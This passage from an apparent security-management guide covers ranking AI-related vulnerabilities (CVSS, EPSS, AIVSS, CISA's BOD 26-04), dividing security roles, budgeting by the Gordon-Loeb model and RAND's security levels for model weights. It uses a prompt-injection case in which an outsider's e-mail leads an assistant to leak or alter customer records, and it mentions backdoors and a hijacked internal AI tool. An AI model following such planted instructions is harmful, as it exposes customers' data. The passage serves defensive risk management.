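After the red team reports its findings, the firm has to rank them. Most firms start with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, an analyst records how the attacker reaches the system, how complex the attack is, and whether it requires an account or help from a user. The analyst then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

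The e-mail assistant example shows how much the result of an attack depends on what the system is allowed to do. In both cases below, an outsider sends an e-mail with hidden instructions and the model follows them.

| | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant may do | Read one incoming e-mail and show the employee a summary | Read and change all customer records and send e-mail |
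| What the attacker achieves | A false summary | Stolen and altered customer records |
| Confidentiality | None | High |
| Integrity | Low | High |
| Availability | None | None |
| Exploitability part of the score | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Impact part of the score | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 5.3 (medium) | 9.1 (critical) |

The model is equally easy to mislead in both cases, so the difference in severity comes entirely from the permissions. An engineer who cannot make the model ignore the e-mail can still lower the flaw's severity from critical to medium by removing access.

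*Your AI, My Shell* (2025), a study of AI coding editors, notes that earlier research on prompt injection had mostly looked at chatbots and similar systems that produce text or recommendations, so less was known about agents that take actions. Success rates from chatbot studies may apply to agents, but the severity of a successful attack does not.

Two competent analysts can still score the same flaw differently. The scores above assume that the harm stays within the system that contains the flaw. If an analyst treats the customer records as a separate system, the broad version's score rises to 10.0. A similar choice helps explain the gap between Microsoft's and NIST's scores for EchoLeak.

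CVSS is also poorly suited to attacks that work only some of the time. Its attack complexity metric has only two settings, low and high, so an injection that succeeds in 80% of attempts and one that succeeds in 1% can both score 9.1. Even if the analyst sets complexity to high for the second, its score only falls to 7.4. The ticket should therefore include the success rate the red team measured alongside the score.

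Firms could also score whole routes through an attack tree. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) does this for a clinical assistant, using the exploitability of published flaws to estimate how easy each step is to exploit. Analysts can then compare prompt injection with ordinary web attacks, but a flaw in another product may be much easier or harder to exploit than the one they are assessing.

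### Scores designed for AI

Researchers have found that a threat's severity rating varies a good deal with the scoring method. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) scores the same threats to language-model systems with CVSS 3.1 and with OWASP's general risk rating, which combines likelihood and impact. OWASP's method usually gave the higher severity, and it rated six threats critical, while CVSS rated none that high. Most jailbreaks received the same severity as each other, so the scores would not help a team decide which to address first.

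*SkillVetBench* (2026) looks at agent skills, which are add-ons that give an agent new instructions or tools. Under CVSS 4.0, skills with prompt-injection problems averaged 3.57 and those that exposed data averaged 1.84, both in the low range. A language-model judge still flagged the data-exposing skills as suspicious, because their instructions could lead a running agent to send data out. The two methods disagree, but this does not show that the judge is right about any particular skill.

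OWASP has tried to develop a better measure, the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) presented the current draft in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to the security vendor Spektion, an analyst starts with a flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and then rates ten factors that could amplify the harm an agent does. Each firm rates these factors itself, so the ratings can reflect how it uses the agent.

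OWASP cautions that the AIVSS scoring method uses ordinal scales. A factor rated 2 is worse than one rated 1, but not necessarily twice as bad, so a sum of the ratings can look more precise than it is. Broad permissions may also be counted twice, because they can raise both the CVSS score and the amplification. AIVSS may be most useful as a list of ten factors to consider, with the score as a rough guide.

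Teams with many findings may want a language model to assign the scores, but those scores need checking. *Narratives Mislead* (2026) documents how language models misjudge CVSS severity in reports from HackerOne, a bug-bounty platform through which firms pay outsiders for finding flaws. The eight models it tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, are well behind the current ones, so the error sizes it reports may not hold for newer models.

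### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

AI systems run on ordinary software, so a team that ranks prompt injections must also deal with flaws in its servers, libraries and office programs. The number of reported software flaws rose sharply in 2026. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVE entries by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

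Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the 2026 surge in recorded software vulnerabilities (CVEs) to people searching for flaws with AI. Better record-keeping also contributed. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that GitHub and VulnCheck had expanded their cataloguing and added old records.

Teams that planned staffing around the central forecasts were underprepared. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, gave a median forecast of about 59,000 published vulnerabilities (CVEs) for the year, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). The forum raised this to about 66,000 by June. The February range extended to almost 118,000, so a team that had prepared for the upper end would have been ready.

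Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) gives VulnCheck's figure of about 1.4% and says VulnCheck added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue of exploited ones during the year. Dividing that number by 100,000 gives the same percentage, which suggests that the 1.4% may include older flaws first exploited in 2026. The figure is also rough partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of published flaws but not the number of exploited ones. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, deliberately avoids dividing one count by the other.

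If the number of known flaws doubled and the percentage exploited stayed the same, twice as many flaws would be exploited. That did not seem to be happening in the summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* reports that VulnCheck found nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and that early exploitation had not kept pace with the number of new CVEs. Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) likewise reported in July that there was no rise in the US government's catalogue.

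VulnCheck had counted 1,363 cases by mid-November, which suggests a much faster pace after June. Some of the increase may come from old cases that were added late, but the reassuring conclusion drawn in the summer is out of date.

Attackers are also moving faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Clubic describes one case in which VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded an attempt to exploit flaws in a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US database.

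### Choosing 5,000 flaws to fix

Attackers may never exploit a flaw that has a high CVSS score. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* compares a flaw scored 9.8 that nobody is exploiting to one scored 7.2 that attackers are currently using. A team that ranks flaws by severity alone would fix the unexploited one first.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that someone will exploit a published flaw within 30 days. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes EPSS as a machine-learning model that draws on about 1,400 signals, including published attack code and dark web activity, and updates them daily.

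Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares two ways of choosing which software flaws to fix, using about 239,000 published flaws and the attacks recorded over the following 30 days. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 74.6% of the exploited flaws, but required fixing 50.7% of all flaws. With EPSS, a team could have covered roughly the same share of exploited flaws by fixing 6% of all flaws.

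At a rate of 1.4%, attackers exploit roughly 1,400 of the year's 100,000 flaws. A team that can fix 5,000 flaws and chooses them at random fixes 5% of the total, including about 70 of the exploited ones.

The estimate for the EPSS ranking assumes that its coverage also applies to this year's flaws. The team can fix 5% of them, slightly less than the 6% in the comparison. If coverage falls in proportion, from 74.6% to about 62%, the team catches about 870 flaws.

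| How the team chooses 5,000 flaws | Exploited flaws it fixes | Share of the 1,400 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | about 70 | 5% |
| At random among those with CVSS 7 or more | about 103 | 7% |
| By EPSS, with 62% coverage | about 870 | 62% |
| With perfect foresight | 1,400 | 100% |

Choosing which flaws to fix by how likely they are to be exploited catches about twelve times as many exploited flaws as choosing at random. Even so, it leaves about 530 exploited flaws unfixed, and more than four-fifths of the fixes go to flaws that nobody exploits.

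The assumed coverage could be too high. In Empirical Security's data, attackers were exploiting about 4% of all published flaws, and many of those were old flaws with a long record of attacks. A model has less evidence about new flaws. Empirical Security, which measured EPSS's accuracy, also helped create it and sells support for it. If coverage were half as good, the team would still catch about 435 exploited flaws, six times as many as it would by choosing at random.

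A newer version of EPSS may do better. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 for the version released in June 2026, compared with 0.514 for its predecessor on the same data. A random ranking would score around 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

No firm runs all the affected software, so no team has to deal with all 100,000 flaws. An accurate inventory of what a firm runs may remove more flaws from its team's queue than any scoring system. The supermarket refrigeration flaws, for example, are urgent for a grocer that uses that controller, but a law firm can ignore them however high they score.

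### Decision trees and deadlines

A team that has scored a flaw must still decide what to do about it. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed with CISA, uses a decision tree instead of a score. The analyst answers a few questions about the flaw, and each combination of answers leads to an action, such as fixing it immediately or waiting for routine maintenance. Different organisations can use different trees, since a software maker and a hospital have different decisions to make.

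US federal agencies now have to use a version of this method. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued in June, set out four questions: whether outsiders can reach the vulnerable system, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether an attacker can automate every step, and whether a successful attack gives total or only partial control. CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE number, so agencies only have to answer the first themselves.

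The answers give 16 possible combinations, which Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) sorts into five deadlines:

| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| Three days, plus a check for intruders | Known exploited flaw that gives total control |
| Three days | Exposed system, with a flaw that attackers can automate and that gives total control, but no known exploitation |
| 14 days | Most other known exploited flaws |
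| 60 days | Internal system, with a flaw that attackers can automate but that gives only partial control |
| Next major upgrade | None of the four risk factors applies |

The check for intruders is necessary because a patch closes the way in but does not remove someone who is already inside.

CISA tried the method at one large agency. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that 1% of the flaws there fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The agencies must meet all the deadlines by 7 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet of how well they can meet them. The starting point was poor, as organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, and the median time for a full fix was 43 days.

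Some practitioners doubt that the method will be carried out well. In Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, Denis Calderone of the AI security firm Suzu Labs wonders who will make sure that agencies assess risk properly and not as a formality. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws with no patch.

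Prompt injection often falls into both gaps. If the red team makes the firm's own e-mail assistant leak data, the finding will usually have no CVE number, so it gets no EPSS estimate and no answers from CISA. The firm can still answer the four questions itself. Anyone can send the assistant an e-mail, so outsiders can reach it, and a program can send thousands of them. The firm's logs may reveal earlier attempts, and the red team's success rate can take the place of a forecast. The assistant's permissions determine how much control the attacker gains.

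CISA also gives an agency longer to install a patch if the agency takes the vulnerable server off the public internet. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes such measures as a legitimate way to change the deadline. The firm can do something similar on the day the red team reports by withdrawing the assistant's permission to send mail and its access to customer records. The model will still follow instructions in a stranger's e-mail, but the flaw will then match the version that scored 5.3, and the engineers can turn to something more urgent.

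## Dividing the work and the budget inside a firm

An engineer can withdraw the e-mail assistant's access to customer records in a few minutes. The sales staff who rely on those records may object, so someone needs the authority to overrule them. Someone also has to pay for a safer design that restores the access later.

### Who does what

Many firms struggle to say who owns the risk when an AI system makes a bad decision, according to CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition. The paper divides security work among leaders, engineers, operations staff, compliance staff and red teams. A firm that buys AI also needs lawyers and purchasing staff, and a board that limits how much risk executives may accept. For the e-mail assistant, the division could look like this:

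| Role | What it does | What it should not decide alone |
|---|---|---|
| Product team | Draws up the threat model, sets permissions and fixes findings | Whether the risks it leaves unfixed are acceptable |
| Machine-learning team | Chooses the model, tests new versions and watches for changes in behaviour | Which company data the model may reach |
| Central security | Sets rules for all AI systems, monitors them and leads the response to attacks | Whether a product is worth its risk |
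| Red team | Attacks the assistant and reports what worked | Which findings the firm fixes first |
| Legal | Interprets contracts and privacy law, and works out whom to notify after a leak | Whether a technical control works |
| Procurement | Obtains security evidence and commitments before the firm signs | Whether that evidence is technically sound |
| Executive risk owner | Pays for controls and accepts or refuses the remaining risk | Risks above the board's limit |
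| Board | Sets the limit and checks that executives keep to it | Individual fixes |

The product team should not accept its own remaining risks, because it gains from an early launch. Central security may refuse too much, because people blame it for a breach but rarely credit it for a successful product. A better risk owner is the executive whose department profits from the assistant, here the head of sales. That executive might still take too much risk, since a breach may come only after the year's bonus has been paid. The board can counter this by capping the loss that one executive may accept and by having the head of security report to it directly.

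The firm should also decide in advance who may switch the assistant off. Responders to a prompt injection have to restrict access to the model, filter its output for sensitive data, and save the prompts and responses for investigators, because, as CoSAI points out, they cannot stop the attack by disconnecting one infected computer. Afterwards they must find out which decisions the compromised model influenced. If central security needs the product team's consent to act, an attack that begins on a Friday night may continue until Monday.

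### Central, embedded and mixed teams

Suppose a firm has 20 product teams that use AI and four security specialists who understand it. Each team changes a prompt, tool or model every two weeks, and each specialist can properly review one change in that time.

If the four work as a central team, they can review four of the 20 changes. They apply the same standard everywhere, and no product manager sets their pay. But they often see a design only when it is finished, and teams waiting in the queue have a reason to describe their changes as minor.

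If the firm instead places each specialist in a product team, four teams get advice from the start of design and 16 get none. The specialists lose some independence, because they now report to managers who want to launch. They also stop seeing each other's findings, so several teams could discover the same flaw in a shared tool without anyone fixing it.

In a mixed form, the specialists stay in a central team to write rules, run shared tests and review the riskiest changes, while one engineer in each product team handles the routine ones. If 20 engineers each spend half a day a week on this, their time adds up to two full-time posts. Responsibility also becomes less clear, because each of these engineers takes instructions from both a product manager and central security.

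A firm with two or three AI products can manage with a central team that reviews everything. With 20, the mixed form is probably best, if the rules state which changes must go to the specialists. These changes should always include giving a model new data or a new way to send data out.

There is some evidence that poor coordination is a problem. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers had built AI into their core business. Ten described departments that worked in isolation, and ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Three mentioned AI councils or steering committees. The researchers did not compare team structures, so the interviews support naming who is responsible for what, but not choosing one structure over another.

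### Pressure to ship code

Product teams increasingly write software with AI, which changes when they think about security. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and then watched them do security-relevant coding tasks with an AI assistant. None of the developers put a security requirement in the first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant danger in the interview. The assistant tended to produce code that worked but lacked protections the developers hadn't requested.

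The developers now thought about security mostly when they reviewed the code, by which point deadlines were close. Years of experience did not reliably predict how well they did. Some had come up with their own remedies, such as restricting the assistant's permissions, keeping prompt templates with security requirements, or asking the assistant what problems remained. Their employers and tools did not support these habits, so each developer had to remember them.

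A central team could make such a template the default for every developer with little effort. It could also schedule time for review, because a team that generates code twice as fast has twice as much to check. The study is too small to measure how common the problem is, and its sessions lasted an hour at most, including the interview. The participants used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since surpassed. A newer model may add more protections without being asked, but it would still lack the firm's own rules about who may see which record.

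### Firms that train models and firms that buy them

A firm that trains its own models has valuable assets that a firm buying models lacks, including the weights, the training data and the computers that process them. Its machine-learning team can reach all three, so central security has to guard against stolen staff accounts and dishonest insiders as well as outsiders. How strong those defences should be depends on which attackers want the weights. A firm that buys a model and trains it further on its own data (fine-tuning) also has to protect that data and the resulting weights.

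A buyer does much of this work through procurement. CoSAI suggests asking suppliers how they manage versions of open-source models, what they do when a model produces harmful output, and whether they can document its limitations. The buyer of the e-mail assistant should also require advance notice of any model change, so it has time to repeat its tests.

Buyers often lack the means to check the answers. Ten of the 15 people whom McCormack and colleagues interviewed said they had to take other companies' compliance on faith, and two described financial pressure on auditors to approve it. Eleven saw a lack of standards specific to AI, and 13 said firms were rushing to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, interviewed no machine-learning engineers, and asked about trustworthy AI in general. The interviews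 are therefore evidence that these problems exist, but they can't be used to estimate how many firms have them.

The World Economic Forum's annual *Global Cybersecurity Outlook* covers more organisations. The share of respondents who said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% in the 2025 edition to 64% in the 2026 edition. That is a large improvement, but respondents were describing their own organisations, and a process could be anything from a short supplier questionnaire to a week of red-teaming.

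Procurement checks never cover the tools that a firm builds for its own staff. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. Futurism reported that month that Binance's investigation found the attackers had prepared for months, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The tool was Binance's own. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element in the theft, since none of the other steps needed AI.

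If Segal is right, defences against AI-equipped attackers would have missed the novel part of the attack, and the firm had to protect its own tool. An internal assistant can have far broader access than a public one, though it may seem less urgent because no stranger is supposed to use it. It needs an entry in the firm's inventory, a threat model and a risk owner, just like a product the firm sells.

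### Choosing controls with NIST's profile

Once the owners are in place, the firm has to choose controls. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide, lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) describes what AI changes about these outcomes under three headings: "Secure" (protecting the firm's own AI systems), "Defend" (using AI for defence) and "Thwart" (resisting attackers who use AI).

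Each outcome has a proposed priority under each heading, from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational). Handling reports of vulnerabilities, for example, has priority 3 under Secure but 1 under Thwart, because attackers with AI can exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale. Thwart applies even to a firm that uses no AI. The firm with the e-mail assistant could start with the outcomes that have priority 1 under Secure or Thwart, compare them with what it already does, and assign an owner and a budget to each gap. If its security staff also use AI to sort alerts, the Defend heading applies too.

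Megas and colleagues call the priorities subjective and expect firms to adjust them. Assessing critical suppliers before a purchase has only priority 3 under Secure. They stress that 3 does not mean unimportant, but a firm that rents its model should probably give supplier assessment a higher priority.

The profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026, but in mid-November its page for the project, now called the *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The priorities may also change. At an April session recorded in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), staff presented four options, including adding a fourth level, rating how far AI changes ordinary practice, and dropping priorities altogether. A firm can use the draft as a checklist, but the priority numbers are too unsettled to tie a three-year budget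 to.

### Following one control from outcome to evidence

The profile lists outcomes. The controls that help achieve them come from the SP 800-53 catalogue and, eventually, its AI overlays, which NIST renamed COSIS in October 2026. One outcome, PR.AA-05, is that firms define, enforce and review access permissions. It has priority 1 under both Secure and Thwart and corresponds to twelve controls, including AC-06, least privilege, which the firm has already applied to its assistant's mailbox. The table traces AC-06 to something an auditor can check.

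| Step | For the e-mail assistant | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome PR.AA-05 | Access follows a policy that someone enforces and reviews | Head of security adopts it |
| Control AC-06 | Each user and program gets only the access its task requires | Central security selects it |
| Adaptation to AI | The assistant has its own account, which no other program shares | Central security and the machine-learning team |
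| Setting | The account can read one employee's mailbox and cannot send mail | Product team |
| Test | An e-mail tells the assistant to fetch a colleague's mail, and the mail server refuses | Red team |
| Evidence | A dated export of the permissions, the server's record of the refusal and a signed list of exceptions | Central security keeps it |

A written policy only proves that the firm intended to limit access. The export proves that the limit existed on a certain day, and the server's record proves that it worked at least once. SP 800-53A, the companion guide, likewise tells assessors to examine documents, interview staff and test the control. NIST says firms can reuse this guide with the overlays. The evidence can go out of date, because the product team may give the account new permissions the following week.

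The third row of the table draws on the only overlay text that NIST has released, an annotated outline for predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts when machines will fail (NIST, January 2026). NIST advises separate identities for training pipelines, deployed models and monitoring agents, with each account limited to specific datasets and computers. The outline covers eleven controls as examples, mostly adding explanation and leaving the basic requirement of each unchanged. This supports the view that ordinary security controls cover much of what AI needs. However, predictive systems are an easy test of that view because they don't follow instructions in e-mails from strangers.

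Overlays for language-model assistants, agents and AI developers are due later. NIST planned to release the first two volumes as drafts by mid-2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if resources allowed. In October 2026 the NIST project page still listed only the January outline. The overlays assume that a firm already has SP 800-53's standard controls for moderate-impact systems in place, so a small firm without them should start there.

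### How much to spend

The firm still has to decide how much all this is worth. In 2002 Gordon and Loeb, in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, proposed a model that compares the cost of security with the losses it prevents. The model needs *v*, the probability that an attack succeeds against the present defences, and *L*, the loss if it does. (If an attack is not certain to come, *L* is the loss multiplied by the chance of one.) It also needs a curve that describes how the probability of a breach falls as the firm spends an additional *z* dollars. One of their two curves, in its simplest form, is

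*S*(*z*) = *v*/(α*z* + 1),

where α measures how much each dollar achieves. Suppose that *v* is 0.2, *L* is $50 million and α is 10⁻⁶ per dollar. The expected loss *vL* is then $10 million. The first $1 million of spending halves the probability of a breach from 20% to 10%, while the second only lowers it to 6.7%.

The net benefit of spending *z* is the expected loss it prevents minus its cost:

(*v* − *v*/(α*z* + 1))*L* − *z*.

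The firm should stop where one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives *v*α*L*/(α*z* + 1)² = 1, so

*z* = (√(*v*α*L*) − 1)/α.

Here *v*α*L* is 10 and its square root is about 3.16, so the best spend is about $2.2 million. It lowers the probability of a breach to 6.3% and leaves the firm $4.7 million better off on average than if it spent nothing more.

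| Assumptions | Best additional spend | Probability of a breach afterwards | Spend as a share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.2m | 6.3% | 22% |
| Loss of $25m | $1.2m | 8.9% | 25% |
| Initial probability of 40% | $3.5m | 8.9% | 17% |
| Each dollar achieves four times as much | $1.3m | 3.2% | 13% |
| Each dollar achieves half as much | $2.5m | 8.9% | 25% |
| Each dollar achieves a tenth as much | $0 | 20% | 0% |

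The answer depends heavily on α, the hardest number to estimate. A red team can measure how often attacks succeed before and after a new control, but attackers adapt, so the measured improvement may not last. As controls become less effective, the firm should at first spend more to compensate, but once they are weak enough, it should spend nothing on them.

Gordon and Loeb also found that the most vulnerable information is not always the best place to spend. With their other curve, *v* raised to the power α*z* + 1, and the same *L* and α, the best amount to spend is $1.7 million when *v* is 20% and $14.8 million when it is 90%, but zero when it is 99%. Strengthening a system that is almost certain to be breached can cost more than the protection is worth.

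Prompt injection can put a firm in that position, since it has no complete fix. But *L* is fixed in the model, while engineers can often reduce it. Suppose that withdrawing the assistant's access to customer records would cut the loss from $50 million to $5 million. With the first curve, the expected loss would fall to $1 million, and no further spending would pay for itself. Keeping the access and spending the best amount on defences would cost $5.3 million, including the remaining expected loss. The firm should therefore withdraw the access unless it is worth more than about $4.3 million to the sales department, a figure the head of sales can debate.

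### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

For both of Gordon and Loeb's curves, the best additional spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. If the expected loss is $10 million, the ceiling is $3.7 million, not 37% of the $50 million at stake. The ceiling applies only to spending beyond the firm's existing defences, as Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues (2025) make clear in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks*. Because 37% is a maximum, a firm that spends that much will usually spend too much. With the simple curve in the worked example, the best additional spend never exceeds 25% of the expected loss.

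The model assumes a firm that cares only about average outcomes, decides once, and gets less from each additional dollar. Even these assumptions do not guarantee the ceiling on spending. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed a curve that meets all the original conditions, but under which the firm should spend close to 50% of the expected loss. By relaxing one technical condition on the curve's smoothness, he got arbitrarily close to 100%.

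His curves describe defences that can remove a threat completely. If a $9 million redesign would eliminate the whole $10 million expected loss, and half the money would eliminate only half the loss, the firm should spend all $9 million. Replacing an AI agent with ordinary code could be such a case, because a half-finished replacement leaves much of the danger in place.

*SECAdvisor* (2023), which presents a planning tool based on the model, cites a later proof that the ceiling holds if the curve is log-convex. This roughly means that each extra dollar removes at most the same share of the remaining risk as the dollar before it. Willemson's curves don't meet this condition because the last dollars remove all the remaining risk. He also saw no reason to assume that either of the original curves matches a real system.

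*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) changes the model by letting the attacker also decide how much to invest. In that case, the original model often recommends spending too little, and a rational defender may spend up to the full potential loss. This matters most for firms that attract determined attackers, as Binance did. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model to several periods and finds that a technological shift could lower the best level of spending. For example, a firm that expects much safer agents next year might limit its current agent's permissions and postpone an expensive redesign.

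Callegaro and colleagues add that attacks often come in bursts, for instance after someone publishes a flaw. In their model, each attack temporarily raises the chance of another, and defences lose value as technology ages. In one of their simulations, the underlying rate is 27 attacks per period, but the bursts raise the long-run average to 67.5. In their calculations, a firm that adjusts its spending as attacks arrive does better than one that fixes the amount in advance. This is a reason to hold back part of the annual budget, though they assume attacks during a burst do no more damage than others.

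### When other people bear the loss

The *L* in the model is the loss to the firm itself, as Farrow (2016) notes in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*. A leak from the e-mail assistant would also harm the customers whose records it exposed. Suppose their losses raise the total from $50 million to $500 million. Then *v*α*L* is 100, its square root is 10, and the best spend rises to $9 million, which lowers the probability of a breach to 2%.

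| | Firm spends $2.2m | Firm spends $9m |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to the firm | $3.2m | $1m |
| Expected loss to others | $28.5m | $9m |
| Spending plus all expected losses | $33.8m | $19m |
| Spending plus the firm's own expected loss | $5.3m | $10m |

The larger budget saves everyone together almost $15 million, but it costs the firm $4.7 million more than the smaller one. At $9 million, the firm would be exactly as well off as if it had spent nothing. An executive who considers only the firm's own losses will therefore stop at $2.2 million, unless customers, insurers or the law make the firm pay for the harm it causes others.

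## Choosing how strongly to protect model weights and research secrets

The gap between a firm's own losses and the harm to others can be especially wide at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's 2025 proposal for a US government programme, gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, which leaves the developer's peacetime profits unchanged. Competition further discourages spending on security, because a developer that spends heavily on it loses ground to rivals that do not.

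A frontier developer has to decide which attacker to plan for, when the defences must be ready, and how much research speed to give up for them.

### RAND's five security levels

Most of the vocabulary for this decision comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report based on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior staff at frontier developers. The report deals with weights because they contain the result of everything a developer spends on training. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but someone who had the weights could run it for an estimated half a cent per thousand tokens.

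RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. The attacks range from cracking passwords to bribing staff and breaking in with guns, and only five are specific to AI. The experts scored how feasible each of the 38 was for five classes of attacker. RAND then placed each defence at the lowest security level where attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it addresses. Each level also includes all the defences of the levels below it.

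The attacker classes below follow the definitions that Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint in a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People and time for one operation | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited training, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
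| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The budgets leave out what a state already has, such as undisclosed software flaws, tapped cables and informants. RAND therefore warns against measuring security by the market price of an attack. A web browser flaw might cost $500,000, but a state that has already bought it can use it again for very little.

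The numbered levels are inexact. A system at SL4 "can likely thwart" most operations of the relevant class, but RAND gives no probability for "likely". The most capable states can run more than 100 such operations a year. If a state aimed five of them at one developer, and each had an independent 10% chance of success, there would be a 41% chance that at least one succeeded. The definition of SL5 is even weaker, as it requires only that a system could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

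The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over details of SL3, and disagreed about the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Developers can therefore be more confident in the lower benchmarks than in the higher ones.

### An insider at SL2, SL3 and SL5

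Many defences against outsiders do not help when a researcher with legitimate access to the weights decides to sell them. The researcher already has a password, a security key and a reason to be in the building.

| | SL2 | SL3 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the weights | The whole relevant development team | Up to 100 people through a server that limits output, and up to 50 in an isolated room | Supervised staff only |
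| Where people work with them | On company servers | Through a restricted interface, or on a network with no outside connections | On a completely isolated network, except for serving customers |
| Checks on staff | Security training and phishing drills | Background checks, and extensive screening every six months for those with access | The SL3 checks, plus the integrity tests that SL4 adds |
| Independent layers of defence | No set number | Two | Eight |

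At SL2 the researcher could probably copy the weights. The servers record every access in a log that nobody can edit, so the company might find out afterwards. RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at this level and counts them among the biggest remaining risks.

At SL3 even authorised staff can't simply read the weights. One option is to let researchers run any code on a server that strictly limits how much data comes out. RAND suggests, for example, a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, at which a terabyte of weights would take about 285 years to copy out. A compressed or partial copy can still work well, so RAND advises assuming that a thief needs at most a tenth of the data. Copying out a tenth would still take about 28 years.

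RAND also suggests a more generous limit of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need two months. In a year, those accounts could take out 60% of a terabyte, far above the total of 1% that RAND gives as an example elsewhere. A developer should therefore cap the combined output as well as each person's share.

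Security also starts to slow research at SL3. Popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally (interpretability research) needs full access to the weights, so it does not meet the SL3 benchmark. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access. Others considered restricting access that far unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Interfaces that let researchers run experiments without reading the weights can ease this conflict by reducing the need for direct access.

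Colleagues can also help by reporting worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest. A simple way to report concerns costs little compared with a new data centre.

At SL5 the researcher would work under supervision, on a network with no outside connection, and inspectors would routinely check devices. Each of the eight layers of defence should hold even if all the others fail, so an accomplice in the security team would not be enough.

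### The SL5 Standard and why it starts with buildings, chips and people

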